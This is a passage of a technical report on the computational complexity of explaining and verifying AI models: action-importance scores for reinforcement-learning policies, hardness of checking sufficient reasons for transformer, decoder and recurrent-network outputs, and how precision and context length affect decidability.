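An explanation of a policy in a random environment can also identify which actions mattered. In *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation*, Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023) let the user choose a *predicate* d, a property that a state either has or lacks, such as "the agent is in a hole". They assume a deterministic policy and random transitions with known probabilities.

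The *utility* u(a) of an action a in a state s is the probability that d holds after the agent takes a and then follows its policy for k steps. The *importance score* compares this with the alternatives:

imp(s, a) = u(a) − average of u(a′) over the other actions a′ available in s.

A score of 1 means that a always leads to d and the other actions never do. A score of −1 means the reverse, and 0 means that a is as likely to lead to d as the other actions are on average.

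One of the test problems is Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.6 and slips to either side with probability 0.2 each. Suppose there is a hole immediately to the agent's left. The probability of falling into the hole on the next move is 0.6 if the agent chooses left, 0.2 if it chooses up, 0.2 if it chooses down, and 0 if it chooses right. The score of "left" is 0.6 − 0.4/3, or about 0.47.

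In one recorded run, the agent chose "left" in such a position and avoided the hole by luck. The action still scored 0.315 over the full horizon, the highest of the five actions in the run, because the score measures what the action made likely, whether or not it happened. Since "left" leads to a hole at least 60% of the time, this score also implies that the other actions led to one at least 28.5% of the time on average.

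By default, k is the length of the run, regardless of when the action occurs. The score of the last action therefore depends on states well beyond the end of the run. This matters little for a permanent event, such as falling into a hole, but it can matter for a temporary one, such as a drone having a clear view.

### How the difficulty grows with the horizon

Saulières and colleagues prove hardness using the problem of counting cliques, the fully connected sets of nodes in a graph. An agent colours its current node red and jumps to a random unvisited node, repeating this until k nodes are red. The predicate holds if the red nodes form a clique. Its probability is the number of k-node cliques that contain the starting node, divided by the number of k-node sets that contain it.

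For example, let nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and connect node 4 only to node 3. Starting from node 1 with k = 3, the red nodes are equally likely to be {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} or {1, 3, 4}. Only the first set is a clique, so the probability that the red nodes form a clique is 1/3. Computing these probabilities for every starting node would reveal how many cliques the graph has.

Counting cliques is #P-hard when k is part of the input, so the same reduction makes computing importance scores #P-hard. No algorithm for these scores can therefore be polynomial in both the horizon and the size of the environment, unless every counting problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. By itself, this result would still allow an algorithm that takes 2^k · N² steps, where N is the size of the instance. For k = 5 and N = 1,000, that is 32 million steps.

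*Parameterised complexity* addresses that possibility. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in k if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) · N^c steps, where f is any function and c is a constant. Counting k-node cliques is complete for a class called #W[1], and researchers generally assume that no #W[1]-hard problem has such an algorithm. Computing the importance score is #W[1]-hard when k is the horizon. If the assumption holds, the exponent of N must therefore grow with the horizon. An algorithm that takes N^k steps would need 10^15 steps for the example above.

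The proof needs an environment in which the number of possible successors grows with the graph. If each step has at most three successors, as in Frozen Lake, listing all scenarios takes time of about 3^k times a polynomial, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. The problem remains #P-hard even with two successors per step, because an environment can flip coins and evaluate a formula as Pachet and Roy's generator does. (These two observations are the report's own.) The #W[1] result is therefore most relevant to environments with many possible responses at each step.

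Finding a single extreme future is hard too. *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning* proves that finding a policy's best-case, worst-case or most probable scenario is W[1]-hard. W[1] is the yes-or-no counterpart of #W[1]. The most probable scenario corresponds to a text generator's most probable text. The paper approximates the worst and best cases in linear time by training a second policy to control the environment, as an opponent for the worst case and a helper for the best.

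### Keeping only the likely futures

To save time, Saulières and colleagues follow every possible transition for the first part of the horizon and only the most probable one for the last n steps. They tested this with runs of five actions on Frozen Lake, the board game Connect Four, and a task in which four drones spread out over a windy map. In Connect Four, the randomness comes from the opponent's moves. With n = 4, the average time fell from 21.5 to 0.33 seconds in Connect Four and from about 28 to 0.8 seconds for the drones. Even the exact scores for the drones involve a simplification, because they are calculated using the most probable wind for the other three drones.

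With n = 4, the approximate scores have an average similarity to the exact scores of between 0.918 (Connect Four) and 0.967 (the drones), where 1 means identical. But the paper's similarity measure can give high values even to poor approximations, because it divides the error by the largest error possible, which would require every score to be wrong by 2. Real scores are much smaller. In the paper's example of a lost Connect Four game, five scores of zero would have a similarity of 0.92 to the exact scores.

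A more informative measure is how often the approximation selects the same most important action. Averaged over all values of n, it did so in about 87% of runs in Frozen Lake, 87% to 89% for the drones and 76% in Connect Four. A user of the faster approximation would therefore see a different action highlighted in about a quarter of Connect Four runs, even though these were only five moves long.

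### Working backwards in short windows

For longer runs, the backward method of Saulières and colleagues looks ahead by only a small constant number of steps l, instead of k:

1. Take the last l actions of the run and compute their exact importance scores for d, with horizon l.
2. Select the action with the highest score, and let s be the state before it.
3. Find features of s that are enough to make d likely. Among all states that share these feature values, a proportion of at least δ must reach d within l steps with at least the same probability as s.
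4. Make these feature values the new predicate, and repeat with the l actions before s.

The method stops at the start of the run, or when the state before the selected action has no chance of reaching the current predicate.

With three successors per step, 12 steps give 3^12 = 531,441 scenarios, while four steps give only 81, a saving by a factor of 6,561. With at most b successors per step, a window has at most b^l scenarios, which explains the polynomial bound for constant windows mentioned earlier. (When there are few states, as on a small lake, one can also avoid the long list by merging scenarios that reach the same state.)

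The published pseudocode mistakenly stops as soon as the next window reaches the start of the run, without scoring that window. In the earlier example of Bob and his fridge, it would select "eat" and never reach "shop". The description above follows the paper's text and worked example instead.

Redefining the predicate creates a new difficulty, because a state can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets of features. In the paper's example, an agent sets n features one at a time. The first n − 1 can be 0 or 1, and the last can also be n. The agent succeeds if the sum is at least n + (n − 1)/2. Suppose the first n − 1 features are all 1 and the last is still unset. Setting the last to n succeeds if at least half of the others are 1, so any (n − 1)/2 of them form a minimal set. For n = 41, there are about 138 billion such sets, and the complete predicate would have to list them all as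 alternatives.

The method therefore computes only one set, by greedy deletion. Because the condition is a proportion and is not monotone, the result is only *locally minimal*, meaning that no single feature can be removed, although several together might be. Even testing whether a set is locally minimal is #P-hard. Saulières and colleagues argue that this is still progress, because the method now counts states instead of whole scenarios. For states with n features and a run of k steps, the total time is at most f(n) · b^l · k for some function f. The time no longer grows exponentially with the length of the run, but it now does with the size of the state.

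That size can be large. A Connect Four board has 42 cells with three possible contents each, which gives about 10^20 combinations, though many are impossible in play. Each test also samples just ten states, so its result can be wrong. At δ = 0.8, a set whose true proportion is one half would pass about 5% of the time.

The paper illustrates the method with one 12-action run for each problem:

| Problem and predicate | Window l | δ | Time | Scores of the selected actions, from the last to the earliest |
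|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: reach the goal | 4 | 0.7 | 2 s | 0.114, 0.102, 0 |
| Connect Four: win | 3 | 0.8 | 10 s | 0.726, 0.113, 0.003, 0.003 |
| Drones: clear view for one drone | 3 | 1 | 13 s | 0.114, 0.008, 0.09, 0.034 |

In Connect Four, three of the four selected moves helped build the winning diagonal, although the method scored only the last three moves directly for winning. Most scores shrink quickly because the predicates become too specific. In Frozen Lake, the first new predicate required only that the agent be 13 squares from its starting point. The next specified its position, its previous position and the location of a nearby hole. None of the four preceding actions made this state noticeably more likely, so the search ended halfway through the run.

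### An exact answer to a changed question

The backward method computes exact scores, but after the first window they measure how much an action helped to reach an intermediate condition rather than the outcome the user asked about. Saulières and colleagues warn that each new condition is only a possible cause of the one after it, so the causal link to the outcome can become very weak.

Scoring actions over the full horizon and over shorter windows can give different answers. In an invented run, an agent picks up a key with its first action, cannot drop it, and takes 11 more actions that do not affect the key. The predicate is that the agent holds the key at the end. Over the full horizon, the first action scores 1 and the others score 0. With windows of four actions, every action in the last window scores 0, but the method must still select one. It then makes "holds the key" the new predicate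 and repeats the process in the preceding window, so it returns at least two irrelevant actions before it reaches the first window. A user who sees only the selected actions would overestimate their importance, so an explanation should also show the scores.

Sampling approximates the answer to the original question by simulating many futures after each available action and counting how often d holds at the end. The error depends on the number of simulations, regardless of how many scenarios there are, whereas the error from keeping only the likely transitions doesn't shrink with more computation unless n changes. Sampling is therefore better for finding which action most affected the outcome of a long run, unless the differences between actions are tiny. The backward method produces a chain of intermediate conditions that may show how the agent reached the outcome, which scores alone do not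 provide. No published comparison appears to test how often the two approaches select the same actions.

Unlike the previous two approaches, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) proves upper bounds on a probability that hold for every fill-in. It does this for policies that choose their actions at random. The method groups similar states and bounds the probability of each action within a group. It then calculates the highest probability of failure within k steps that these bounds allow. The true probability can't exceed this value from any starting state in the group. If the groups are too broad, the bound is too high to be useful, so the method splits groups in which the policy's behaviour varies a lot.

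We propose using this bound for explanations, with all states that share the held features as the starting states. If the bound is below the threshold, the held features are a sufficient reason for a low risk of failure. If it is above, they may still be sufficient, because the bound can overestimate the risk.

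## Transformers: explanations that must hold for inputs of any length

The fill-ins considered so far replace tokens or features but never add any, because a classifier of images or loan applications has a fixed number of inputs. A prompt can be any length, so an explanation of what a text system will do whenever certain words appear must also cover the infinitely many prompts longer than the one observed. For some transformers, checking such an explanation is undecidable, even if the model only accepts or rejects a text.

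### Holding tokens while the text grows

Suppose a spam filter rejects a message if more than half of its words are on a list of spam words. It rejects the message "win cash tomorrow" because "win" and "cash" are on the list. Among three-word messages, those two words are a sufficient reason for the rejection. If the message can continue, they are not sufficient, because one more harmless word lowers the share of spam words to half and the filter accepts the message. Even all three words are not sufficient unless the explanation also fixes where the message ends.

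We therefore count the end of the text as one more input part. Holding it fixes the length and gives the earlier definition. If the end is free, a fill-in is any string of any length that has the held tokens in their original positions. One could also keep only the order of the held tokens and allow insertions between them. Most of the hardness results below apply to both versions, because they are true even when the explanation is empty.

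### From emptiness to explanation

The *emptiness problem* asks whether a model that accepts or rejects strings accepts none. Checking a sufficient reason is at least as hard, by a short reduction (the report's own):

1. Run the transformer on any one-token string.
2. If it accepts, it does not accept "none", and the problem is solved.
3. If it rejects, ask whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for the rejection. With nothing held, every string is a fill-in, so the answer is yes exactly when the transformer accepts no string.

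If emptiness is undecidable for a family of transformers, then so is checking whether a reason is sufficient. Settling for a minimal reason helped for networks with a fixed number of inputs, but it doesn't help here. When the empty set is sufficient, it is the only minimal reason, so an algorithm that finds minimal reasons would also decide emptiness.

If a set is not a sufficient reason, a program that tries all strings in order of length will eventually find a counterexample, but if the set is sufficient, the program will run forever. No other method can confirm every sufficient reason either.

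Questions about small changes to a prompt are still easier to answer. Inserting, deleting or replacing at most k tokens in a prompt of n tokens gives a prompt of at most n + k tokens, so there are only finitely many edited prompts to check. Deciding whether at most k edits can flip the output is still in NP when k is written in unary. A user can therefore find out exactly whether three edits could have changed an output, even if no algorithm can check the model's sufficient reasons.

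### Encoders that recognise tilings

The main results on emptiness come from *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, in which Sälzer and colleagues study *encoders*, transformers that read a whole string and accept or reject it. Their satisfiability problem is to decide whether an encoder accepts at least one string, which is the emptiness problem with the yes and no answers swapped.

They themselves make the link to explanations. In their example, a spam detector has a set of warning symbols, and a user wants a minimal subset such that the detector rejects every message containing all the symbols in it. They identify this subset as an abductive explanation. An accepted message that contains all the symbols in a candidate subset refutes the candidate, but they write that finding one certifies it. Certifying the candidate requires showing that no such message exists. The link still holds, because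 answering whether such a message exists also answers whether the candidate guarantees rejection.

By the first theorem, satisfiability is undecidable for encoders with three features. First, the vector for position i contains the number i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. Second, a small ReLU network can process the attention scores. Third, attention is hardmax, with tied positions sharing the weight equally.

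The proof uses a tiling puzzle. An instance lists the tile types, the pairs allowed side by side, the pairs allowed one above the other, and the required first and last tiles. The tiles fill a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, for any number of rows. A string describes a tiling by listing its rows in order, so row 1 is position 1, row 2 is positions 2 and 3, row 3 is positions 4 to 6, and row 4 is positions 7 to 10. The tile directly below position k in row r is at position k + r. For example, position 5 is in row 3, so the tile below it is at position 8.

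Four layers are enough to check a tiling written this way:

1. The first two layers compute the row and column of each tile. The sums in the position vectors help here, because 1, 3, 6 and 10 are the positions where the rows end.
2. The third layer has one attention head for the previous tile, one for the next tile and one for the tile below. A ReLU network compares what they retrieve with the rules.
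3. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position, and the encoder accepts if the tiling breaks no rule.

A row of tiles can record the memory of a Turing machine at one step, and the row below it can record the memory at the next step. For a suitable set of tiles, a valid tiling exists exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine halts. The empty set is a sufficient reason for the encoder's rejections exactly when the machine runs forever.

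These encoders can handle arbitrarily large numbers exactly, which no computer does. But Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem stays undecidable at *logarithmic precision*, where the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. This is enough because every number in the construction is at most polynomial in the length. For example, at position i = 1,000,000, the sum 1 + 2 + … + i is about 5 × 10¹¹, which takes 39 bits.

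They left open whether the result depends on hardmax. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) showed that it does not, because emptiness is also undecidable for softmax transformers with only two attention layers, no positional encoding and no masking. Such a model is insensitive to token order, but it can test polynomial relations between token counts. For instance, if x is the number of a's in a text and y the number of b's, a transformer that accepts when x² − 2y² = 1 accepts a text with three a's and two b's, because 9 − 8 = 1. Deciding whether any text passes such a test means deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm solves it. According to the paper, the key results also hold at logarithmic precision.

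### What a fixed number of bits changes

Both undecidability proofs need numbers that gain bits as the text grows, but deployed models store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16. Sälzer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is decidable for such fixed-precision encoders, and in NEXPTIME if the positional encoding is periodic.

The proof shows that if such an encoder accepts any string, it accepts one of at most exponential length. With a fixed number of bits, attention can make only a limited number of distinctions, so a much longer accepted string must contain a stretch whose removal doesn't change the output. The length of this stretch is a multiple of p, so the tokens after it keep the same position vectors. Repeating the cut shortens the string to at most exponential length. An algorithm can therefore guess an accepted string within that length and run the encoder on it.

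"Exponential" here is relative to a size that adds up the vocabulary, the number of layers and heads, the dimension of the vectors, the period p and the number of bits b. This explains a gap in the results. Satisfiability is NEXPTIME-hard for fixed-width encoders with arbitrary positional encodings, but Sälzer and colleagues give no matching lower bound for periodic ones. The hardness proof uses a triangle with exponentially many rows, and the encoder has to reject any string that is too long, so it must distinguish exponentially many positions. It can number 2^b positions with b bits, but a period that long would make the encoder exponentially large, because the period counts towards its size in the periodic case.

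For texts of limited length, satisfiability is NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, as noted earlier, depending on whether the limit is in unary or binary. Checking an explanation asks the opposite question, so its classes are coNP and coNEXPTIME. In the case of a binary limit, finding a minimum reason is in coNEXPTIME too. To prove that no reason with at most k tokens exists, one can list a counterexample for each candidate set. There are at most 2ⁿ sets for a prompt of n tokens, so the whole list is still only exponentially long. (This argument is the report's own.)

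### Accepted strings of doubly exponential length

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a different kind of recogniser, the *unique-hard-attention transformer*. Each position attends only to the other position with the highest score, and a fixed rule breaks ties by choosing the leftmost or rightmost candidate. A mask can limit attention to earlier or later positions, but the transformer has no other positional information. The number of bits needed for each value in the computation is at most polynomial in the size of the transformer, regardless of the length of the text.

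A small transformer of this kind can force its inputs to be very long. In an example from the paper, the accepted strings have the form

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a # … # 1111 b #

where the four bits before each letter count upwards and the letters must follow some rule about which may be neighbours. At each # sign, an attention head finds the most recent earlier # and compares the bits in front of the two signs. Every accepted string has all 16 blocks, which makes 96 symbols. With N bits the transformer grows only polynomially, but the string needs 2^N blocks.

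The second exponential comes from repeating the count. Each complete count stands for one row of a grid, and the N bits give the column number. To compare a tile with its neighbour in the previous row, an attention head gives the highest score to positions with the same column number. The rightmost rule then picks the latest of these, which is in the previous row. So a transformer of polynomial size can check a grid with 2^N columns and any number of rows.

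Such a row is long enough to record the contents of an exponentially large memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues use a machine that treats 2^n memory cells as a binary number and counts from all zeros to all ones. This takes at least 2^(2^n) steps, and each step fills a row, so the shortest accepted string has more than four billion rows for n = 5. For n = 10, the number of rows has at least 309 digits.

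Because the rows can simulate any machine with exponential memory, emptiness is EXPSPACE-hard. For the upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the transformer into a formula of *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements about order such as "every b comes directly after an a". The formula can be exponentially long, and deciding whether any string satisfies it takes memory polynomial in the formula's length. Exponential memory is therefore enough, so emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same strings is also EXPSPACE-complete.

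The translation also determines the complexity of explanations, although the paper does not discuss them. A short formula can state that the held tokens are in their original positions. Together, this formula and the transformer's formula describe all the fill-ins that the transformer accepts, so the held tokens are a sufficient reason for a rejection exactly when no string satisfies both. A program can find a minimum reason by testing every set of tokens, reusing the same memory each time. Checking a sufficient reason and the minimum problem are therefore both EXPSPACE-complete for unique-hard-attention transformers.

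### Why the two bounds are compatible

The last two results appear to contradict each other. Bergsträßer and colleagues' transformers work at fixed precision, and a model without positional encoding has the shortest possible period. Yet the shortest strings these transformers accept can be doubly exponential in length, while Sälzer and colleagues guarantee an accepted string of singly exponential length.

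The difference is that in Sälzer and colleagues' encoders, every position attends to the whole text, and hardmax averages over all tied positions. Suppose we swap two tokens whose positions differ by a multiple of p, leaving the last token in place. The averages and the encoder's output stay the same, although adding numbers in a different order may change them slightly through rounding. No attention head in such an encoder can therefore pick out the most recent # sign. A mask lets each position attend to a different part of the text, and the rightmost rule selects the nearest match within that part.

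Consistent with this account, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* shows that the complexity drops to NEXPTIME if every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties in favour of the leftmost one. Attention then finds the first match in the text instead of the latest, so it cannot compare a row with the one before it. If every layer breaks ties in favour of the rightmost position instead, the problem remains EXPSPACE-hard.

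The EXPSPACE-hardness proof does not automatically apply to softmax models with fixed precision. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe their transformers as an overapproximation of such models and leave to future work how succinct softmax models can be. They also note that the hard cases all contain large counters, so models that cannot represent such counters might be easier to verify.

### From recognisers to generators

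All these models return a single verdict instead of generating text. But a unique-hard-attention transformer whose layers all attend only to earlier positions works like one step of a *decoder*, the kind of transformer that generates text. Explaining the first token that this type of decoder writes is therefore also EXPSPACE-hard if prompts can have any length.

Sälzer and colleagues left out models that generate text because their expressive power makes formal reasoning "trivially impossible". Whether it is impossible depends on how many tokens the decoder generates, how precisely it computes and how much text it can read. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a definition in which a decoder generates a set number of tokens and accepts the prompt if the last one is a designated symbol. The earlier tokens are its intermediate steps.

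Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that decoders with logarithmic precision and polynomially many steps recognise exactly the problems in P. By a standard argument, it follows that no algorithm can decide whether such a decoder accepts at least one prompt. Given a Turing machine, one can check in polynomial time whether a text is a complete record of the machine's run from start to halt. Some decoder therefore performs this check, and it accepts at least one prompt exactly when the machine halts. The problem remains undecidable when the decoder's output is limited, because the record is in the prompt.

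The argument also works for a single fixed decoder, which is closer to how people use language models. The prompt begins with a description of a machine, followed by a supposed record of its run. If the description is held fixed and the rest of the prompt can vary, the description is a sufficient reason for a rejection exactly when the machine never halts.

Limiting the length of the free part changes the result. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers a similar fixed decoder with logarithmic precision and a fixed program that flags certain outputs. The start of the prompt is given, a stated number of bits after it are free, and the horizon is written in unary. Deciding whether some choice of the free bits leads to a flagged output is NP-complete, so certifying that none does is coNP-complete. The second problem is the same as checking whether the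 start of the prompt is a sufficient reason for an unflagged output, and it is no harder here than for a one-shot network.

### Precision and context in the newer proofs

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar result for softmax attention. Its decoder simulates a machine that stores whole numbers in a few counters, and it gets the counter values from how often certain tokens occur in the text so far.

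Without positional encodings, Jiang and colleagues' basic type of decoder program cannot recognise palindromes, so it is not Turing-complete. It can still recognise every set of strings of one repeated letter that a Turing machine can, which is enough to make emptiness undecidable. Proving that a type of decoder is not Turing-complete therefore does not show that its explanations can be checked. With relative positional encodings, the decoders become Turing-complete for all strings.

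The precision in this construction has to grow with the length of the run. Li and Wang's constant-size transformer needs a longer context window instead. A window proportional to the prompt gives it enough memory to check a record of another machine's run, so emptiness is undecidable here too. However, its positional encoding has to be adjusted for each window length.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use arithmetic much closer to what is used in practice. Their decoders have softmax attention and round both activations and attention weights. Each decoder simulates a given Turing machine correctly up to a preset number of steps, and its depth and width grow only with the logarithm of that number. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for texts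 of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

This construction does not make emptiness undecidable, because each decoder has a preset limit, but it does give a hardness result for bounded lengths. The fixed part of a prompt states an instance of a NEXPTIME-complete problem, and the free part contains an exponentially long certificate, which a decoder of polynomial size can check. Checking a sufficient reason is therefore coNEXPTIME-complete for these low-precision softmax decoders when the limits on prompt and output length are written in binary.

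| Construction | Attention | Precision | Text the decoder can read | Emptiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Logarithmic | Everything so far | Undecidable |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Grows with the run | Everything so far | Undecidable |
| Li and Wang | Hard | Constant | Window proportional to the prompt | Undecidable |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Almost constant | Everything up to a preset limit | Decidable up to the limit |

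(The last column and the coNEXPTIME result are the report's own inferences from the constructions.)

None of these rows describes a decoder that stays exactly the same for every input length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed decoder with finite precision cannot do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even with intermediate steps. Rotary positional encodings eventually repeat at finite precision, and small attention weights round to zero.

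Unlimited precision helps less than one might expect. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one token, other than the last, in a text of n tokens can alter the scores for the next token by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the model. In a long enough text, no such change can then flip a next token that leads by a fixed margin. Jiang and colleagues avoid this dilution by multiplying the attention scores by log n, which keeps attention focused as the text grows.

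The bound is weak at realistic lengths. For a model with 32 layers and C = 1, it stays below 1 only beyond about 10⁶⁸ tokens. It also leaves the emptiness problem open, because emptiness can be undecidable even for a model that is not Turing-complete. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes general positive decidability results for transformers as unexplored.

### Which theorem covers a deployed model

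The most important fact to establish is whether the system accepts prompts of any length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, call unlimited length a useful abstraction and note that real context windows have a fixed size, such as 256,000 tokens. If a service refuses prompts longer than a fixed limit, only finitely many prompts are possible, so none of the undecidability theorems applies to it.

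If the service accepts prompts longer than the transformer's window, the answer depends on how it handles the text that does not fit. The table combines Cui and colleagues' results on the power of such systems with textbook facts about emptiness. It assumes that the transformer has a fixed window and fixed precision.

| Text that does not fit | Emptiness |
|---|---|
| The system discards the oldest tokens | Decidable |
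| The system replaces text with a summary of bounded length | Decidable |
| The text waits in a queue until the model reads it | Undecidable |
| The model can write to an unlimited external memory and read from it | Undecidable |

A system that keeps only a window of recent tokens has few useful explanations that hold for inputs of any length. If the explanation leaves the end of the text free, a long enough ending can push all the tokens it fixes out of the window. Those tokens are then a sufficient reason for the output only if the system gives the same output for every possible full window.

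With summaries, checking takes only polynomial memory. The argument for this is again the report's own. Cui and colleagues show that such a system reads the prompt only once, from left to right. A checker can therefore guess a counterexample one token at a time, check that it matches the held tokens, and store only the current window and its place in the original prompt. This puts the problem in PSPACE, even though the prompts can have any length.

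The remaining conditions concern the model itself and depend on the kind of theorem. An upper bound, such as membership in NEXPTIME, covers a deployed model only if the model meets every assumption of the proof. A hardness or undecidability result concerns a whole family of models, so applying it to a single model requires a version in which the model is fixed and only the prompt varies, as in the result on leakage.

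The coNP bound for prompts of limited length applies, for example, to a language model that labels messages with a single token and has softmax attention, 16-bit numbers, a mask that limits attention to earlier tokens, and a maximum prompt length of 256,000 tokens. The undecidability theorems do not cover this model, because its precision is fixed and its prompts are limited. The mask puts it outside Sälzer and colleagues' NEXPTIME bound, and the softmax puts it outside Bergsträßer and colleagues' EXPSPACE result.

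## Recurrent networks, policies with memory and unlimited horizons

A *recurrent network* reads each token once and keeps only a *hidden state*, a list of numbers it updates after each token, whereas a transformer can look back at every token in its window. Many policies with memory work the same way as recurrent networks, with observations in place of tokens. When the input or the run has no length limit, the size of the hidden state largely determines whether anyone can check an explanation.

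### A recurrent network as a finite automaton

If a recurrent network's hidden state has D units of k bits each, it can take at most 2^(kD) values. As Bergsträßer and colleagues point out, the network is then a finite automaton. Its states are the possible hidden states, and each token moves it from one to another.

Deciding whether the network accepts no strings at all (emptiness) is in PSPACE. If the network accepts any string, it accepts one that never visits the same hidden state twice, because cutting out a loop leaves a shorter accepted string. A program can guess such a string one token at a time, storing only the current hidden state and a counter that ends the search after 2^(kD) tokens. With 100 units of 16 bits there are about 10^481 possible hidden states, but storing one takes only 200 bytes.

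The same program can search for a counterexample to a sufficient reason, by copying the held tokens at their positions and guessing the rest. To find a minimum reason, it tries every set of tokens. If the network also generates text, its hidden state and its last token determine everything it writes afterwards, so even an unlimited horizon stays in PSPACE, as it does for a fixed window. All these problems are also PSPACE-hard, because the hidden state can hold the memory of a polynomial-space machine and a ReLU network can compute the machine's next step. (The derivations in the last two paragraphs are the report's own.)

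The same questions are EXPSPACE-complete for unique-hard-attention transformers. The shortest string that such a transformer accepts can have at least 2^(2^n) tokens, even when the transformer's size is polynomial in n. A recurrent network that accepts the same strings needs at least about that many hidden states, so storing its hidden state takes about 2^n bits, or more than a billion for n = 30. Translating a transformer into a recurrent network does not make its explanations easier to check, because the network may be exponentially larger.

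Recurrent networks are nevertheless the more expressive of the two. At fixed precision, they can recognise any set of strings that a finite automaton can, while these transformers recognise only some of them. For example, a recurrent network needs only one bit of hidden state to tell whether a string of a's has even length, which no unique-hard-attention transformer of this kind can do.

In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) study a newer family of recurrent language models and also find that precision matters.

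| Model, with prompts of any length | Emptiness |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network, k bits per unit | PSPACE-complete |
| State space model, fixed number of bits | PSPACE-complete or in EXPSPACE, depending on how the instance encodes the bit width |
| Unique-hard-attention transformer | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Recurrent network or state space model, unlimited precision | Undecidable |

The encoding of the bit width, like that of the horizon, matters because a short binary number can specify a very large value. The first row assumes that k is written in unary.

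Alsmann and Lange show that satisfiability for state space models with a maximum prompt length is NP-complete when the limit is written in unary. When it is written in binary, the problem is PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME. Checking a sufficient reason is again in coNP for unary limits and in coNEXPTIME for binary limits.

### Unlimited precision

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1995 that recurrent networks with unlimited precision can simulate any Turing machine. The key is that a single number can store a whole stack of bits. In a standard encoding, each bit b becomes the base-4 digit 2b + 1, with the top of the stack first. The stack 1, 0 is then

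3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16.

The network reads the top bit by computing 4 · 13/16 − 2 = 1.25 and limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 1. It removes that bit by computing 4 · 13/16 − 3 = 1/4, which encodes the remaining stack, a single 0. Two such stacks can hold a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the head. Each stack bit takes up two binary digits, so a 16-bit fraction can hold only eight stack bits.

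Hosseini and colleagues use this power to prove that verifying a policy over an unlimited horizon is undecidable. In their proof, the environment returns the policy's last action as its next observation, and the verifier must decide whether the first number in the action ever exceeds a given constant between 0 and 1. A theorem from *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2018), by Yining Chen and colleagues, implies that no algorithm can decide this for every recurrent policy.

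A policy without memory is enough if the environment's state consists of real numbers. Michael Akintunde and colleagues had already claimed such a result for policies made of ReLU networks in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2022). Hosseini and colleagues object that the proof builds a rounding function from ReLU units, which is impossible because rounding jumps from one value to the next and a ReLU network is continuous.

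The conclusion still holds, by this report's own argument. The stack encoding needs no jumps because a number whose top bit is 0 lies below 1/2 and one whose top bit is 1 is at least 3/4, so a continuous function can change value in the gap. Suppose the action consists of the next contents of both stacks and the machine's next state, and the environment copies the action into its own state. A memoryless ReLU policy then simulates the machine, with the environment as its memory. Adding the switch from the earlier proofs makes it undecidable whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for the policy never taking a certain action.

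Akintunde and colleagues also consider *branching-time* properties, which can distinguish what some continuation of a run does from what every continuation does. Checking these can be hard even over a short horizon. Suppose the environment chooses the bits of an assignment one at a time and the policy then evaluates a Boolean formula on them. A property of the form "for some first choice, for every second choice, …" can express any quantified Boolean formula, so checking it is PSPACE-hard from a single starting state. Many explanations need only one alternation. For example, "whatever the other features are, the goal stays reachable" has a "for all" followed by a "there is". For a unary horizon, checking it is the mirror image of a Σ₂ᵖ problem, one level above coNP. (These two observations are also the report's own.)

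### Smooth activation functions

LSTMs and GRUs, the usual recurrent units in reinforcement learning, use sigmoid and tanh functions instead of ReLUs. No known algorithm can always check even a single step of such a network with exact real numbers. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) traces this to an open problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. He asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function.

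An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify these networks, because an equation with exponentials can express each activation function. For example, y is the sigmoid of x exactly when y · (eˣ + 1) = eˣ. For the converse, Isac and colleagues need a third function, NLReLU, defined as ln(max(0, x) + 1). The three functions together yield the natural logarithm, since for x between 0 and 1

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 · tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

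Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a verification query can then express products and a restricted exponential function. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that deciding statements about that restricted function is enough to solve Tarski's problem. Verifying networks with sigmoid, tanh, NLReLU and ReLU is therefore decidable exactly when Tarski's theory is. NLReLU is rarely used in practice, and it is not known whether the converse holds without it.

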